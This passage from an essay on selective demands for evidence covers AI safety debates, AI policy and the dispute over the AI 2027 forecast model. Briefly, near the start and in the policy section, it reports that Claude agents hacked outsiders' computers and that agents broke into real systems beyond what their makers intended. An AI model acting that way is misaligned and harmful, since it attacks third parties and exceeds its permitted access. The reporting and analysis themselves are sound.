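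Anthropic has also accepted a comforting explanation too readily. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of AI companies, about a letter Anthropic wrote to Congress. The letter said that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best explained by a faulty configuration, not by misaligned goals. A faulty configuration may explain how Claude could reach other people's computers, but not why it attacked them. Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

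To its credit, Anthropic has published much that weakens its own case. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz picks out several of these disclosures, including an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, which a company that wanted only to reassure people would have left out.

### An argument that nobody wanted to read

METR asked Anthropic for better evidence that its models are safe. Some people think safety researchers should likewise have to give better evidence that AGI can be made safe at all. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a man who believed that lasting AGI safety is impossible complained of isolated demands for rigor. He said that people judged his side's formal argument for impossibility more strictly than their own intuition that safety is possible in principle. He also said that most of his conversations with researchers ended before they got past the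 basic premises.

Gregory Lewis, another forum user, had told him that the community would go on ignoring him unless he met its bar, whether or not that bar was ideally too high. The proponent agreed that in practice he had to work with the community as it was, but objected that this left a possibly unreasonable standard in place. A third user was much angrier and called Lewis's advice a bad-faith ultimatum.

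Lewis's advice about how to get a hearing was probably right, but it doesn't answer the charge, because it would be just as good for someone dealing with a community that unfairly ignored sound arguments.

Researchers have a better defence, which is that they can't read everything, and choosing what to read isn't the same as deciding what is true. A physicist who throws away designs for perpetual-motion machines unread is using her time sensibly, and she might refuse to read even a design with no obvious mistake. This defence is weaker when a correct argument would change everything the reader is working on. Suppose that one in 200 impossibility arguments is sound, and that checking each takes ten hours. Finding the sound one would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of one researcher's time, which would be little for a field to spend on learning that its main goal is unreachable.

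The two claims also need different kinds of proof. A single design that would stay safe is enough to show that lasting safety is possible, but showing that it is impossible requires ruling out every design, including those nobody has thought of yet. Readers therefore have good reason to examine an impossibility proof line by line, and its premises about real AI systems need evidence even if the proof is formal. But nobody has produced such a safe design, so the belief that lasting safety is possible still rests on intuition.

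Researchers can reasonably look for a way to make AGI safe with only an intuition that one exists, just as doctors look for cures they may never find. But if they use that intuition to dismiss the impossibility argument unread, or to assure the public that AGI can be made safe, they are relying on a claim with less support than the one they reject, and the charge of isolated demands for rigor is fair.

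### Waiting for evidence before regulating

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy should be guided by a scientific understanding of AI's risks and how to reduce them. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to such calls in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agreed that evidence is indispensable, but warned that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they demand too much of it before regulating. They added that calls for better evidence had helped delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s.

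The history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show that Bommasani and his colleagues were wrong. The more serious problem is that evidence is harder to gather for some dangers than for others. Researchers can measure a harm that has already happened more easily than an unprecedented one, and companies control much of the information about their own products.

Suppose that 10 out of 100 AI products are seriously dangerous. Outside researchers get access to 30 of the 100, chosen regardless of danger, and they detect a dangerous product 80% of the time. On average they will find 2.4 of the 10. A government that regulates only proven dangers will leave the other 7.6 unregulated, even if every study is honest. If the law gives researchers access to all 100 products, they will find eight on average using the same methods. However, if they also wrongly condemn 5%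 of the safe products they study, the wider access will raise the average number of false alarms from 1.35 to 4.5.

The government in this example gets better results by making companies supply evidence, without ever lowering its standard of proof. This is close to what Casper and colleagues recommend. They argue that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people find, study and debate the risks, and they propose 15 goals toward that aim, such as outside assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

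Demanding evidence before regulating favours inaction when the law lets companies release models unless somebody proves harm. If the law instead barred companies from releasing a model until they had shown it was safe, the same lack of evidence would stop them. Someone who demands proof only for government action, and never for leaving things as they are, is making an isolated demand for rigor unless she can defend that default.

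Bommasani and colleagues don't fit this description well, because they also called for more research and more transparency from developers. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. The AI Futures Project disputes their view of AI but found that it shared many of their proposals, including whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and described the two groups as perhaps 75% allies.

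The two sides disagree more about what to do before the evidence arrives, though events have moved Narayanan and Kapoor somewhat. In September 2026, they wrote that nobody could yet be certain whether AI would give hackers a lasting advantage over defenders, but that there was enough evidence to justify urgent action. Someone who fears misalignment might ask why it doesn't deserve the same treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that agents have already broken into real computer systems, and that strengthening defences restricts hardly anybody. But those agents were also doing something their makers hadn't intended, which gives Narayanan and Kapoor less reason than they had in 2025 to resist light precautions against misalignment.

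## When the charge deflects a fair request: the dispute over the AI 2027 forecast

An accusation of selective rigor can be accurate and still leave a fair question unanswered. Suppose the columnist asks a man who forecasts an AI catastrophe what evidence he has, and he replies that she never asked the engineers for any. They then argue about the standards in her old columns and never discuss the evidence for his forecast.

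He may not be deflecting on purpose. The reply is often true, and looking through someone's old columns is much easier than finding evidence about machines nobody has built. But asking selectively doesn't make her question any worse. If Cosma Shalizi, who is as demanding about everything else as he is about IQ, had asked it, the man would still need to answer. Nearly every critic has let some weak claim pass, so if only perfectly consistent people could ask for evidence, hardly anyone could. Jotto999 made a similar complaint when Bensinger accused him of isolated demands for rigor.

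In June 2025, the forecasters behind AI 2027 answered their main critic's questions directly. Elsewhere, people argued at length over whether one of the forecasters' defenders was applying a double standard to the critic's manners.

### A story with a model behind it

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story, written up by Scott Alexander, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and automates the economy within a year or two. Whether it then kills everyone depends on what governments do. Five research supplements and some simulation code accompanied the story. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

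The forecasters explained in a footnote on the front page that their median dates were somewhat later than the story's date of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had moved his own median to 2028 before publication, but thought that rewriting the whole story to happen a year later would take too long.

The most detailed criticism came from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). He had planned to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail, until he saw how far it was spreading. He examined only the prediction of when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

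The simpler of the forecast's two methods starts from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can handle. An 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, roughly the level in early 2025, means that AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. The two main forecasters each guessed what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years and his co-author chose a month and a half. They then projected when AI would reach those horizons.

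### Infinity in 45 months

The forecasters gave about 40% of the probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is:

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months

So the curve fits infinitely many doublings into 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite around the start of 2029. The 45 months don't depend on the starting horizon. titotal reports that a Reddit user changed that horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the full simulation still gave 2035 as its median date for a superhuman coder. On the curve alone, an AI that started at 15 nanoseconds would take about 44 months to reach 15 minutes, then pass every longer horizon in the final month.

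The superexponential curve also means that the definition of a superhuman coder has surprisingly little effect on the forecast date. Lifland's threshold is a time horizon 80 times as long as his co-author's. If the horizon doubled steadily every 4.5 months, getting from the lower threshold to the higher one would take another 28 months. On the superexponential curve, it takes less than eight.

A curve that goes to infinity can still be a good approximation for a few years before it breaks down, as titotal acknowledged. But he wanted strong evidence for choosing this curve and didn't find any. Nobody had explained why each doubling should be 10% faster, and the original simulations included no uncertainty in that figure.

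His second complaint was about the other main curve, labelled "exponential", which had about another 40% of the probability. The forecasters assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research and applied that effect to every curve, so this one wasn't really exponential. When titotal ran their formula for the effect backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated in the same supplement that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

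The forecasters preferred their second method, which begins by asking when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks in machine learning. Their write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, and the fit gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027. But the simulation didn't use that result. It used ranges that the forecasters had entered themselves:

| Source of the estimate | 80% range for matching the best human score |
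|---|---|
| Curve fitted to past scores | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Lifland's estimate | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| His co-author's estimate | August 2025 to November 2026 |

At first titotal called the write-up's account of this a falsehood. He withdrew the word and apologised after finding the forecasters' ranges in a table he had overlooked, but he still thought most readers would assume the fitted curve fed into the simulation.

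He also found that a graph the team had shared widely as its prediction hadn't come from the model. The graph left out the two earliest data points, which made the curve look like a better fit, and its caption listed each doubling as 15% easier, although the model used 10%.

### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that the graph was not representative of the model and apologised for it. He agreed that the write-up should say that the "exponential" case grows faster than an exponential, and that the forecasters had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgement. He thought it plausible that RE-Bench shouldn't be in the model, since it was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time horizons. The project also paid titotal $500 for the mistakes he had found.

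In one of the mistakes, the forecasters drew the opposite conclusion from the one their evidence supported. They had noted that AI companies were releasing models sooner after finishing them, and counted this as a reason to expect progress to accelerate. But if a company finishes two models 12 months apart and holds the first back for seven months and the second for one, the public sees them six months apart, so progress looks twice as fast as it was. Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

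He disputed the larger conclusions. He thought a forecast should include important effects even when nobody has good data on them, and that forecasters should adjust a model's inputs by judgement. He conceded that the choice of superexponential curve was "fairly arbitrary" but found titotal's alternative less plausible. He also defended the idea of superexponential growth, arguing that an AI should find it easier to go from tasks that take a century to tasks that take a thousand years than from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. Even without superexponential growth, he said, the model gave more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

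Lifland had the stronger argument about RE-Bench. The forecasters had guessed that the maximum score was 2.0. When titotal used a program to choose the top of the S-curve, the program put the maximum at about 0.5, which was plainly wrong because people had already written solutions that scored 1.0.

Lifland first wrote that none of this would move his overall median much, but later added a note saying that it might. An updated model, which he had released shortly before the critique, gave medians of 2029 and 2030, with a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

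A LessWrong commenter named Thane was not satisfied with this answer. He said he gave real weight to the forecasters' intuitions, but that choosing curves to match those intuitions produces a different kind of evidence from simply extrapolating an existing trend. Lifland mostly agreed. He had tried not to tune the model to fit his beliefs, but accepted that he had probably done so to some extent and that its many adjustable numbers were a reason to distrust the forecast.

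Lifland could have asked whether titotal was equally strict with other forecasts, but he never did. Titotal ended by saying he was confident that AI software couldn't rapidly improve itself without more hardware, and offered no model for that claim there. Even if titotal had applied a double standard, the doublings would still have added up to 45 months.

### The word "bad"

The argument about manners began when Zvi Mowshowitz replied to titotal point by point in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He called the substance excellent and accepted several of the criticisms. He agreed that the nanosecond experiment had exposed a real flaw, although he thought the acceleration was meant to start only once AI could do tasks lasting several minutes.

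But Mowshowitz objected to the word "bad" in the title. He argued that readers would have known without it that titotal disagreed, and that its main effect was to lower the forecast's standing among people who read only the headline. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, had defended the title, arguing that titotal wanted to tell a wider community that a prestigious model didn't deserve its prestige, and that a title has to say so briefly. Mowshowitz replied that he hoped for a different goal.

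A commenter called this "such an isolated demand for rigor". The commenter wrote that AI 2027 had also tried to raise the standing of certain beliefs, using "symmetric weapons", meaning methods of persuasion, such as a gripping story, that work equally well for true and false claims. The commenter was about 95% sure that Mowshowitz hadn't substantially criticised AI 2027 for this, and wanted him either to stop criticising people for seeking status or to criticise them consistently.

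Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and had helped with AI 2027, denied there was a double standard. He admitted he was biased, but thought nothing about AI 2027 was nearly as crude as calling an opponent's work bad in a title. He also pointed out that dozens of people, perhaps hundreds, had commented on drafts before the publicity began. The commenter answered that titotal's critique had appeared on forums and focused on technical points, while AI 2027 had relied on storytelling and a large media campaign.

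The dispute was about whether the two works were alike, which anyone making the charge has to show. Habryka thought a blunt title was much worse than a well-told story, and the commenter was more suspicious of the story. Neither changed the other's mind about that, but they narrowed the disagreement. The commenter agreed that someone could consistently be happy with AI 2027 and unhappy with titotal, for instance if they objected to how he had treated other people's work. The charge applied only to the reason Mowshowitz had given, that titotal wanted to lower the forecast's status.

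The commenter seems to be right on that point. If seeking status is the fault, AI 2027 sought far more of it. Mowshowitz could have defended himself by objecting only to the method. Another commenter did this for him, saying that writers in these circles normally avoid using a title to attack the standing of someone's work. Others looked for counterexamples. One found a recent headline on Matthew Yglesias's blog that called a piece of work "bad", and another cited an Alexander title saying that a writer had "sold out". The commenter who had made the charge ended up supporting the norm, but wasn't enthusiastic about applying it here.

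So the participants learned something about what they expected of titles, but nothing about when superhuman coders would arrive. It would be unfair to accuse Mowshowitz of using manners to avoid the technical criticism, since he addressed it at length in the same post. He came closer to avoiding it when he listed the headlines of titotal's other essays, several of them sceptical about AI's abilities, and added that he wasn't saying titotal had an axe to grind, "but it is what it is". Even if a grudge led titotal to spend his spare time checking 300 lines of code, it wouldn't explain what he found there.

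### Who had checked the model?

The argument about manners did produce some useful information about how AI 2027 was reviewed. After Habryka described how many people had reviewed it, someone asked him whether any of them had noticed the problems titotal found. Habryka didn't know, but a member of the AI 2027 team answered that the timelines model had received about 5% as much effort as the story. The team had sent the model's write-up to everyone who saw the later drafts, but almost none of them seemed to have looked at it. A few professional forecasters had reviewed it more closely, mainly to supply their own estimates for its inputs, and nobody had raised titotal's criticisms.

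The story's many reviewers were therefore weak evidence for the model. Habryka didn't think this mattered much, because he saw the model as a rough check on the story rather than its source. He compared it to a quick estimate in the middle of a blog post. Kokotajlo thought this understated the model's role. He recalled that the team had developed the story and the research together over several months, and that an early, crude version of the model had helped them choose 2027. He said they would have rewritten the story if the later model had made that year look implausible.

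Tyler Cowen linked to the critique under the heading *Modeling errors in AI doom circles*, called it excellent, and said it vindicated his long-standing view that talk of AI doom needs "traditional peer review and formal modeling". Mowshowitz thought this was absurd. He wrote that the way to get a good answer on the internet is to post a wrong one and listen to the corrections. In his view, the system had worked, because titotal's critique was itself peer review.

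A reader of his post defended peer review. The reader explained that an independent editor asks anonymous experts to look for faults before publication, and the authors have to deal with them before anyone else relies on the work. The reader argued that most people who read AI 2027 couldn't check its methods. They would see many pages of serious-looking analysis and assume the authors knew what they were doing, and few would ever see the critique. The reader accepted that peer review is slow and needs reform, but said authors can have both kinds of review.

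The admission about the early reviewers supports this reader's view. About eleven weeks passed before anyone published a detailed account of the faults in a model that had reached perhaps a million people. That account came from an unpaid volunteer who might never have looked at the model if the story had been less popular. An equally faulty model with a few thousand readers might never have been checked.

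It is less clear whether a journal would have done better. Its reviewers might not have read the code, where titotal discovered that the simulation ignored the fitted RE-Bench curve. A journal might also have taken longer than eleven weeks to reply. The AI Futures Project could have got most of the benefit of journal review by paying an outsider to test the model before publication, since it was willing to pay for corrections afterwards.

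Cowen's reading of the episode is also a little one-sided. He had complained for years that nobody would supply a model whose assumptions he could examine. This group had published one, with its code, and titotal could find the errors only because the forecasters had written their assumptions down. An essay saying that AI will probably raise growth slightly can't be checked in the same way, because it contains no formula to run backwards.

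### Is a flawed model better than none?

Mowshowitz mainly objected that a physicist was holding an AI forecast to the standards of physics. He wrote that most claims about the future of AI would fail the same examination much sooner, because people had made them up. People still have to make decisions, and he thought a rough model with stated reasons was a better basis for them than a vague feeling.

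This is close to the charge of an isolated demand for rigor, and it is fair against titotal's request that models have strong theoretical support or fit existing data well before anybody bases decisions on them. No forecast of transformative AI meets that standard, including a forecast that nothing much will happen. But most of his complaints, such as the one that a graph did not come from the model it was supposed to illustrate, don't depend on the standards of physics.

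*The practical value of flawed models*, a LessWrong essay replying to titotal, makes a related objection. It praises his critique as detailed and careful, and finds him suitably uncertain about the technical questions, but much too confident that people shouldn't popularise forecasts like AI 2027. His reason is that readers base serious life decisions on them. The objection has some force. A student deciding whether to start a five-year doctorate has to assume something about the next five years. If she ignores every flawed forecast, she will probably assume that those years will resemble the last five, which is also an untested forecast.

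titotal recommended plans that would hold up however AI turns out. That is good advice when such a plan exists, but the student either starts the doctorate or doesn't. Still, a flawed model can be worse than an honest guess if it looks like independent evidence. Suppose the student starts with a 20% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027, which is odds of 1 to 4. She learns that several well-informed forecasters take the idea seriously, and reasonably doubles the odds, which brings her to 33%. Then she sees their model and doubles the odds again, reaching 50%. If the model mostly repeats what the forecasters already believed, she has counted the same opinion twice.

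Thane thought that being the least bad forecast available wasn't much of a defence, because an analysis shouldn't be judged only by comparison with others. Mowshowitz agreed that a model has to reach some minimum quality to be useful, but thought this one did. Both could be right, since a model can be good enough to inform a decision and still need a clear label showing how much of it is judgement, which is why Thane's complaint about presentation matters.

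### The later forecast

The forecasters now expect even faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project reported that all of the update's authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development a great deal. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

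The new dates are still forecasts, and the main evidence for them is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Nobody had that estimate in April 2025. A conclusion based on it could be sound even if the 2025 calculation was not, so the new dates don't show that titotal was wrong.

The results since then don't settle it either. Todd reported that the 80% time horizon had reached three hours by April 2026. Starting from 15 minutes a year earlier, some of the curves in the dispute would have predicted the following, leaving out any extra speed from AI helping with AI research:

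| Curve | Predicted horizon after 12 months |
|---|---|
| METR's long-run trend, doubling every 7 months | 49 minutes |
| AI 2027's "exponential", doubling every 4.5 months | 1 hour 35 minutes |
| AI 2027's superexponential | 1 hour 55 minutes |
| METR's faster 2024–25 trend, doubling every 3.5 months | 2 hours 42 minutes |

All four predictions were too low. The closest was an ordinary exponential at the recent rate, which titotal had included among six curves that could arguably fit the data. This doesn't refute the superexponential curve. If AI had made progress 10% faster throughout the year, the superexponential prediction would have been about 2 hours 27 minutes, and one rough measurement is not enough to distinguish that from 2 hours 42 minutes. But the result counts against anyone who took titotal's critique as a reason to expect slow progress, though titotal himself hadn't predicted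 it.

Even if superhuman coders arrive in 2027, the model will deserve only limited credit. Its superexponential curve has them arriving by early 2029 whatever the starting horizon, so a correct date would depend little on the measurements used as inputs. If they don't arrive until 2031, the forecasters can correctly say that their updated model of June 2025 gave a 60% to 75% chance of a date after 2027. Finding out whether the formula contradicts the forecasters' other estimates requires checking the formula itself, as titotal did.

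### A test for deflection

Before making the charge, people can ask whether the request would be fair from someone who was equally strict about everything. If it would, they should answer it. They can raise the critic's inconsistency separately, since it affects how far to trust the critic but doesn't supply the missing evidence. If the request would still be unreasonable, they can explain why without citing the critic's record.

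Most of titotal's requests are clearly fair. Anyone could reasonably ask where the 10% came from, and Lifland gave a proper, if unflattering, answer when he admitted that the choice was fairly arbitrary. The request for data to support every part of the model is harder to justify, because anyone who applied that standard to everything would have no forecast to act on. Lifland answered that this wasn't feasible yet without leaving out important effects, and readers can lower their confidence in the forecast accordingly.

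The complaint about the title is also fair. Someone who disliked every attack on a person's standing could reasonably ask titotal to drop the word "bad", which would have been a small change. The commenter who accused Mowshowitz of a double standard was probably right about him, but that doesn't settle whether titotal should change the title. Nanda did address that question, replying that the word quickly gave readers information they needed.

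The reader who defended peer review was asking for ordinary academic standards, and there is no sign that the request was selective. In the same comment, the reader complained that many widely shared machine learning papers are bad and don't replicate because they never went through review. Cowen is more open to the charge, since someone could reasonably ask whether he sends his own predictions about AI and jobs to a journal before announcing them to a conference. But his answer wouldn't show whether the reviewers of AI 2027 had read the code.

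Some fair requests take too much work to meet. Another commenter asked why nearly all serious timelines models start from computing power, and suggested building five simple ones from different fields, such as economics and the history of energy use. The commenter argued that if models agree only because they share an assumption, their agreement shouldn't make anyone more confident. A small team might not have time to build five models, but it can say so and avoid citing the agreement of similar models as if those models were independent.

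Lifland came close to applying the test to himself. He thought Thane's suggested note, warning that the graphs were only illustrative, was too strong, but he agreed that the supplement should perhaps have said prominently how much depended on judgement. He said he had been frustrated when other people's forecasts didn't make this clear, so he was "plausibly" being hypocritical. He hesitated to add a disclaimer because readers outside his community might then dismiss the forecast as useless, though he suspected that this worry might be motivated reasoning. The worry is a poor reason to leave out a true statement about how the model works, because those readers were the least able to discover it for themselves.
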